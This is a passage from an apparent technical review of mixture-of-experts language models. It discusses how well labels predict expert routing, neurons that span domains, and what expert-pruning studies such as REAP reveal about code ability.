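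The team picked another expert at random from layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. It responds to injuries such as bruises, punctuation in code and formulas, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. An expert with many roles can still be used disproportionately for code. The team's chart of text sources was mostly flat, but some experts received far more than their share of tokens from GitHub or arXiv.

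### How much the token alone predicts

Lasy and colleagues turned these features into written descriptions. For each of an expert's 45 most important features, they gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 text in which the feature was active, both where the router chose the expert and where it did not. Sonnet combined this material into one description. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then used the description to judge 100 passages, 15 of which contained tokens that had reached the expert.

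The team compared this with several simpler methods. In one, a passage counted as a match if any of its highlighted tokens was among the 100 that most often reached the expert. In another, a language model summarised the pairs of neighbouring tokens that most often reached it. They also applied the method from *The Expert Strikes Back*. These are the average F1 scores for five layers of gpt-oss-20b:

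| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 0.26 |
| List of 100 tokens | 0.30 |
| Token pairs, summarised by a language model | 0.42 |
| *The Expert Strikes Back* | 0.38 |
| *RouterInterp* | 0.49 |

The token list does barely better than answering "yes" every time, so knowing which tokens an expert usually receives is little help in predicting when the router will choose it. This is strong evidence against a simple lookup table in gpt-oss-20b, although 100 tokens are a tiny part of its vocabulary, and a longer list might do better.

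A fuller test in the paper's appendices avoids that limit. For every vocabulary entry, the team counted which experts it reached most often and predicted the same experts the next time it appeared. They also made predictions from the token together with the one before it, and from the autoencoder features of the hidden state. The table gives the F1 scores for predicting individual tokens' experts:

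| Layer of gpt-oss-20b | Token | Token and previous token | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.79 |

Always answering "yes" would score 0.22 here if the experts were equally popular. The token is a moderately good predictor in layer 4 and a poor one in layer 12. Hayashi and colleagues also found that the token had less influence after the first layers in their C programs, although they studied a different model and measured overlap instead. Adding the previous token helps only a little, so the router must use information from further back or combinations that two tokens don't capture. The features do much better in most layers, but not in layer 16, probably because the autoencoder reconstructs its hidden states least accurately.

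These figures may understate the role of token identity. The tests used about a million tokens, or roughly five per vocabulary entry, so the prediction for a rare token is based on very few examples. In layer 11 of OLMoE, the token alone scored 0.56 and the features 0.74, so token identity explains more there than in the middle of gpt-oss-20b. That agrees with earlier evidence that some OLMoE experts receive certain GitHub tokens nearly every time they occur. But the tests combine all kinds of text, so they don't measure how well a token predicts its experts in source code alone.

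### Why the two papers' scores differ

Herbst and colleagues reported F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts, but Lasy and colleagues got averages of only 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE when they used the same method. Much of the gap comes from the tests. A scorer that always says "yes" finds every positive example, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the fraction $p$ of examples that are positive. Its score is therefore

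$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The first team used ten positive and ten negative examples, so $p$ was 0.5 and a scorer with no information would get an F1 score of 0.67. The second used 15 positive and 85 negative examples, so the same scorer would get 0.26. The proportion of positive examples also affects the scores of good descriptions. In one version, the descriptions from *RouterInterp* averaged 0.47 for precision and 0.64 for recall. A single description with these values would have an F1 score of 0.54, but it would score 0.72 if there were equal numbers of positive and negative examples and its error rate on each kind stayed the same.

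The two studies also chose their positive examples differently. Herbst and colleagues tested their labels on snippets where the expert made some of its strongest contributions. Lasy and colleagues used passages containing any token routed to the expert, and told the scorer not to accept a match based on the token alone. The high scores therefore mean that a short label often describes an expert at its most active, while the low scores mean that the label rarely predicts when the router will choose that expert.

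Both results can be correct. If OLMoE's experts were used equally, each would receive about 250,000 of the two million tokens, while its label is based on 20 snippets. The label could still describe most of what the expert contributes if the contributions that don't fit it are small. Measuring the share of an expert's total output that fits its label would do much to settle the dispute.

The findings about neurons are also compatible with superposed specialisation. An expert could have one set of clean neurons for preprocessor directives and another for spices. Lasy and colleagues similarly point out that experts may represent individual features cleanly even if the router brings unrelated features together.

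Better descriptions are also more complicated. When the team increased the number of features per expert from 25 to 45, the descriptions grew by about 90 tokens and the average score rose by only 0.03. The result is a paragraph covering several unrelated situations, and on average more than half of the "yes" predictions made from it are wrong.

*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, which uses sparse autoencoder features to measure how far experts specialise by meaning. Specialisation did not rise steadily during training, nor did it keep increasing as models got better at predicting text. The paper suggests that there is an optimal level of specialisation, so better models won't necessarily have experts that are easier to label. This is a reason for caution about Herbst and colleagues'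 hope that models with ever sparser routing will become easier to interpret by design.

### Neurons that cross expert boundaries

If an expert combines unrelated roles, the expert may be the wrong unit of analysis. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked instead for the neurons that matter most to each domain. They studied six general models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Their score for neuron $j$ in expert $e$ is

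$$I_{e,j} = \lVert w_{e,j} \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \left(s_e(t)\, a_{e,j}(t)\right)^2}$$

where $a_{e,j}(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $w_{e,j}$ is the vector it writes when active, and $s_e(t)$ is the expert's weight, or zero if the router did not select it. It resembles the measure that Herbst and colleagues used to rank snippets, but applies to one neuron at a time and adds up its contributions over a whole sample.

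For each domain, the team selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is 6,144 neurons per layer, enough to fill exactly eight experts. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% for random sets. The overlap within domains was much higher than the number of selected neurons in each expert could explain, so the samples shared specific neurons as well as experts.

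This result bears on the problem of the false Java expert. Domains contain different tokens, which alone could make their neurons differ. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only token types that occur in all the domains, and most of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained. A token's context therefore affects which neurons contribute, although shared tokens accounted for some of the overlap between domains.

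This comparison treats code as a single domain, so it has no separate results for Python and Java. The team also compared multiple-choice questions with longer written answers on the same subjects, and the selected neurons overlapped by only about 35% on average. All the code samples were written answers, so some of the difference between code and the multiple-choice sets may come from format rather than domain.

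To connect neurons with experts, the team measured how unevenly the neurons selected for only one domain were spread across experts. If code accounts for 10% of all such neurons in a layer but 30% of those in one expert, that expert is enriched for code by a factor of three. The experts enriched for a domain made up 13% to 23% of all experts on average but held 66% to 83% of that domain's exclusive neurons. The router also sent them a larger share of their own domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

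Enrichment and routing are imperfectly correlated. The median correlation ranges from 0.37 in Qwen1.5-MoE to 0.67 in Qwen3-30B-A3B in the detailed results, while the paper's introduction gives 0.42 to 0.71. An expert can therefore be especially important for code and still contain many neurons that serve other domains. This would explain why some studies find experts that prefer a domain while others find no clear boundaries between them.

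Zhou and colleagues also followed neurons through training. In OLMoE, the ranking of experts by importance hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next, with a median correlation of 0.990. The ranking of neurons changed more, with a correlation of 0.939 between successive checkpoints and only 0.337 between the first and last of pre-training. In OpenMoE, whose routing seemed to settle almost at once, the first-to-last correlation for neurons was 0.450. Neurons kept changing rank even between checkpoints where the router moved at most 5% of its load to different experts. A label written for an early version of an expert may therefore no longer fit the finished one, even if the router still sends it much the same tokens.

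## 2025 to 2026: what removing experts shows

Routing charts show how many tokens each expert receives, but not how much the model depends on it, so researchers remove experts and measure how much worse the model becomes. Most of them want to save memory, because a mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its experts loaded even though each token uses only a few. Their tests are also the most direct evidence of which experts the large code models need.

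### Choosing the experts to remove

The simplest rule is to run the model on a sample of text, called the calibration text, and remove the experts that receive the fewest tokens. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, argue that such rules risk removing specialists that run rarely but matter when they do. Their method, router-weighted expert activation pruning (REAP), instead scores an expert by the average length of the vector it adds to the hidden state:

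$$S_e = \frac{1}{|X_e|} \sum_{t \in X_e} s_e(t)\, \lVert \mathrm{FFN}_e(h_t) \rVert$$

Here $X_e$ is the set of calibration tokens that the router sends to expert $e$. Suppose expert A receives 1,000 tokens and adds a vector of length 0.2 for each, while expert B receives ten and adds a vector of length 2 for each. Counting tokens would remove B, but REAP removes A. An older method, expert activation norm (EAN), sums the lengths of an expert's outputs without the router's weights, so it still favours experts that run often.

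REAP removes the lowest-scoring experts in every layer. According to *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), the router loses its rows for those experts, and any shared experts stay. The router still selects the same number of experts per token, so another expert runs in place of each missing one. In the first worked example, the router scores were 0, 2, 1 and −1, and experts 2 and 3 ran. Without expert 2, experts 3 and 1 run, and the weight of expert 3 rises from 0.27 to 0.73. The measured damage therefore includes the effects of the substitute and the new weights as well as the loss of the expert. Pruning also changes the hidden states that later layers receive, which is a reason to score each layer only after pruning the ones before it, as *Prune, Don't Merge* does.

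### Code ability with half the experts

Lasby and colleagues tested REAP on Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct, which has 160 experts per layer. Their calibration text included coding instructions, tool calls and records of agents fixing software, and they did not retrain the model afterwards. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Experts removed | Method | EvalPlus | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified | Multiple choice |
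|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.1 | 43.1 | 54.0 | 75.0 |
| 25% | REAP | 83.1 | 41.6 | 54.0 | 74.8 |
| 50% | REAP | 82.2 | 41.5 | 52.2 | 69.2 |
| 50% | EAN | 77.7 | 38.2 | 53.6 | 59.1 |
| 50% | Fewest tokens | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 50.6 |

EvalPlus has short programming exercises, LiveCodeBench has competition problems, and SWE-bench Verified has bugs from real software projects. The last column averages eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning. With half its experts removed, the model kept about 97% of its average score on the first two benchmarks. Kimi-K2, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost less, falling from 63.1% to 62.4%.

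The last row shows that routing frequency can be a poor guide to which experts to remove. Removing the 80 least-used experts in each layer left the model unable to write working code, while removing a different 80 hardly affected its ability to do so. The damage was smaller in the general model Qwen3-30B-A3B, where removing the least-used half of the experts lowered the average code score from 55.8% to 45.2%, compared with 54.1% for REAP.

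Models with few experts can lose fewer of them before performance drops. Mixtral has only eight per layer, and its code score fell from 29.6% to 16.5% when Lasby and colleagues used REAP to remove four of the eight.

### The effect of the calibration text

All these results depend on the text used for scoring. Lasby and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B with C4, a large collection of web pages, in place of coding instructions:

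| Experts removed | Method | Code score, scored on code | Code score, scored on web text | Multiple choice, scored on code | Multiple choice, scored on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.8 | 55.8 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| 25% | Fewest tokens | 55.3 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 70.9 |
| 25% | EAN | 55.4 | 0.0 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| 25% | REAP | 55.1 | 50.8 | 66.5 | 70.2 |
| 50% | REAP | 54.1 | 21.7 | 50.3 | 58.0 |

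Removing the quarter of experts that EAN ranked lowest on web text destroyed the model's coding ability but left its multiple-choice score almost intact. REAP also removed a quarter of the experts using web text, but the model kept most of its coding ability. The collapse therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the text, and is not enough to show that the quarter removed with EAN contained the code experts.

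Helcig and Alistarh (2026) found a similar contrast in Qwen3-Coder-Next. Their method, Riemannian constrained optimisation, doesn't rely on a separate importance score for each expert. It searches for the set of experts whose removal changes the model's predictions on the calibration text least, while removing exactly the required number. They used either coding instructions or FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed either the same number of experts from every layer or more from some layers than others. The model card for the pruned Qwen3-Coder-Next gives these scores:

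| Calibration and share removed | Split between layers | HumanEval | MBPP | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 74.4 | 76.4 | 71.4 |
| Code, 25% | equal | 68.3 | 68.8 | 65.6 |
| Code, 25% | unequal | 74.4 | 67.8 | 63.8 |
| Code, 50% | equal | 40.9 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Code, 50% | unequal | 72.0 | 69.0 | 54.6 |
| General, 25% | equal | 4.3 | 4.6 | 70.7 |
| General, 25% | unequal | 6.1 | 5.8 | 71.4 |
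| General, 50% | equal | 0.0 | 1.8 | 65.4 |
| General, 50% | unequal | 1.2 | 1.0 | 64.4 |

With coding calibration and an unequal split, the model lost 12,288 of its 24,576 experts and still solved 72.0% of HumanEval. With general calibration, it lost half as many and solved about 6%. The general calibration therefore probably removed experts that the coding calibration kept. Comparing the two lists of removed experts would show how many.

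The model card attributes the contrast to expert specialisation, which is plausible, but the two kinds of test also differ in form. A coding test requires the model to write a whole program, which one wrong token can break, while a multiple-choice test only compares the probabilities of given answers. Calibrating on web pages may also remove experts that the model needs to follow any instruction, because web pages are ordinary documents rather than requests and answers. Lasby and colleagues report that several of their models no longer produced coherent text after calibration on C4. Asking a model calibrated on web pages for a short essay would show whether it had lost only the ability to write code or the ability to write in general.

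The multiple-choice scores also overstate how much general ability remains after experts are removed. Guessing would average about 34% on these eight tests, because five offer about four options per question and three offer two. The coding version's score of 54.6% is 76% of the full model's score, but its margin over guessing is only 55% of the full model's margin.

### Which layers are sensitive

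When half the experts were removed, HumanEval scores differed by 31 points depending on whether the removals were split equally or unequally across layers. Some layers must therefore be able to lose more experts than others.

In August 2026, Sharma and colleagues looked for those layers in the general model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers with 256 experts each. They had it translate programs from one language to another while they masked some of the experts, setting their router scores so low that the router could never select them. The experts they masked were those with the smallest weights, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They then compared each translation with the one that the unmasked model had produced:

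| Layers masked | Share of experts masked | Experts masked | Translations unchanged or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 40% | about 1,020 | 64 of 100 |
| 10–29 | 40% | about 2,040 | 67 of 100 |
| 30–39 | 40% | 1,020 | 80 of 100 |
| All | 30% | 3,040 | 63 of 100 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the early and middle layers are sensitive to losing experts, while the late layers tolerate it. The comparison between early and late layers is fair because both groups lost the same number of experts. But the middle group has twice as many layers, so it lost twice as many experts, and the damage was about the same as in the early group. Per expert, the middle layers may be less sensitive than the early ones.

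The last layers again tolerated the loss of experts in a larger test. Masking half the experts in layers 35 to 39 left 419 of 500 translations unchanged or similar. Masking 30% of the experts in every layer preserved only 150 of 300. Many of the failed translations were valid programs that solved a slightly different problem, and some had pieces of the model's reasoning mixed into the code.

One possible reason is that the router spreads its weight more evenly in the late layers. Its entropy there is 5.30 to 5.35 nats, close to the maximum of 5.55 for 256 experts. The team suggests that if many experts get similar scores, a substitute may do nearly as well.

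But these results may reflect weight size as much as layer. An expert's weights don't show how often the router selects it or how strongly it responds to the tokens it receives. If experts with small weights are dispensable in the late layers but important in the early ones, the same pattern would appear even if all layers were equally sensitive to the loss of a typical expert. The study doesn't compare its results with those from masking randomly chosen experts or experts ranked by use. REAP removed half the experts from every layer of Qwen3-Coder-480B with little loss, so early and middle layers can evidently do without many experts if the choice is good. The two studies also use different measures, since the masking study counts a correct translation as a failure if it differs from the original output.

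Removing experts from the late layers can also hurt performance, as Chen and colleagues found when they blocked the French-exclusive experts in the last five layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Sharma and colleagues also left all experts available but reduced the number selected per token from eight to six. All 100 translations were unchanged or similar. This supports the earlier suspicion that a token's lowest-ranked experts matter little.

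### Experts that every subject needs

An expert whose removal worsens a model's performance on Python may be specific to Python or may contribute to all kinds of input. *The Illusion of Specialization* calls experts of the second kind a "standing committee". The study grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine domains and examined routing in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For each layer and domain, the researchers ranked the experts by average routing weight. To qualify for the committee, an expert had to rank in the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains. From the experts that qualified, the researchers selected those that best combined a high average rank with little variation between domains.

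The committees had one to five experts per layer. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts held 70.5% of the routing weight. The top experts for two domains had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.87 in all three models.

These figures come from the last token of each question, which can exaggerate the overlap. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, so a router that used only token identity could produce the same committee. A second test, on web text in ten languages, supports this doubt. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees, but in the 14 layers with results for both kinds of text, only eight of the 28 committee members on web text had also been members on MMLU.

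The researchers then suppressed the MMLU committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time:

| Layer | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The committee in layer 10 had a single member, so losing one expert may have been enough to ruin the model's answers. But the scores are too low to reflect lost knowledge alone. With layer 26 suppressed, the model still answered 62% of the questions. Guessing among four options on those would have got about 15% of all the questions right, but the model got only 3%, so the intervention probably disrupted the form of its answers. The researchers acknowledge that they did not suppress random experts, or other experts that the model uses equally often, for comparison.

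None of their tests involved writing code. The nearest parallel is the expert that ran at 67% of token positions when Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote C. Removing it might well make the model's C code worse, but that would not show that the expert specializes in C.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, tried to separate experts that prefer a domain from those that influence the answer, which they call driver experts. They studied Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on emotion recognition, MMLU and school mathematics. Their score for a domain expert multiplies how often it runs in domain $D$ by how certain the router is about selecting it:

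$$S_e(D) = (1 - H_e(D))\, A_e(D)$$

Here $A_e(D)$ is the fraction of inputs for which expert $e$ runs, and $H_e(D)$ is the average entropy of the choice between it and all the others. The formula doesn't compare domains, so a committee member that runs in every domain could score highly in all of them. To find driver experts, the team slightly changed an expert's router score and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after. Driver experts had the most influence in the middle layers.

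The team then weakened each group by multiplying its router scores by a factor such as 0.8. Accuracy in mathematics changed as follows:

| Model | Unchanged | Domain experts weakened | Driver experts weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 80.1% | 78.1% | 75.2% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 84.6% | 81.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 81.2% | 80.4% | 75.0% |

Weakening the driver experts did more harm than weakening the domain experts in all three models, which fits the idea that an expert's use and its influence are different. On MMLU, however, the difference was at most 1.5 percentage points, and in DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE weakening the domain experts did more harm. Hu and colleagues also report average gains of 2.08% from strengthening domain experts and 3.00% from strengthening driver experts. These averages are doubtful, because the mathematics scores after strengthening are identical for the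 two groups in every model, which suggests a copying error. Multiplication is also an awkward way to weaken an expert, because it lowers a positive score but raises a negative one, for example from −1 to −0.8.

### What a removal proves

If a model loses half its experts and still solves as many Python problems as before, the remaining half is enough for those problems. This result does not justify two further conclusions that people might draw from it.

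The experts that remain after pruning may serve many purposes besides Python. After REAP removed half the experts of Qwen3-Coder-480B, the model still scored 69.2% on the general tests, far above guessing, so the remaining experts were not limited to code. Zhou and colleagues likewise found neurons for several domains inside single experts.

The other is that the removed experts did nothing for Python. Imagine experts A and B can both process loops. Removing either one does no harm because the other takes over, but removing both leaves the model unable to write a loop. Removing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. The removed experts may also hold knowledge that the tests don't cover, such as how to use an unusual library.

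Damage is also ambiguous. If a model can't write Python after some experts are removed, those experts may have contained knowledge of Python, but they may instead have helped the model follow instructions, or the experts that replaced them may have disturbed later layers. And if a typical expert combines unrelated topics, as *RouterInterp* argues, removing it should damage several abilities.

### A removal test by programming language

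None of the removal studies discussed here compares programming languages. The coding benchmarks for Qwen3-Coder-480B and Qwen3-Coder-Next are all in Python, so a version that could no longer write Rust could score just as well. Sharma and colleagues used programs in several languages but did not report the effect of masking for each language.

A suitable test would score the experts separately on Python and Java solutions to the same tasks. The solutions should include the answers a model writes as well as its prompts, since routing on a prompt can be a poor guide to routing on the answer. The researcher would then remove the experts that matter much more for one language than for the other, and run the resulting programs in both languages. If $D_{P,J}$ is the drop in the Java score after removing the Python experts, and the other terms follow the same pattern, the specific damage is

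$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{P,P} + D_{J,J}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{P,J} + D_{J,P}\right)$$

Suppose removing the Python experts lowers the Python score by 30 points and the Java score by 28, and removing the Java experts lowers the Java score by 29 and the Python score by 27. The specific damage, meaning how much more the experts' own language loses on average, is only 2 points, so both sets serve code in general. If the drops in the other language were 3 and 5 points instead, the specific damage would be 25.5 points. The researcher would also have to remove randomly chosen experts that are used equally often, taking the same number from each layer, to find out how much damage any such removal causes.

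Even a large difference could come from the tokens. Removing the false Java expert from the earlier example would affect 30% of Java tokens but only 5% of Python tokens. Performance would probably drop more on Java, and the test would seem to confirm, wrongly, that the expert specializes in Java.

Masking can avoid this problem because researchers can apply it to selected tokens. They could block an expert only at tokens that occur in both languages, such as `return` or an opening bracket, and equally often in each. If the model's predictions still became much worse in Java than in Python, the expert would be doing something for Java that the tokens alone don't explain.
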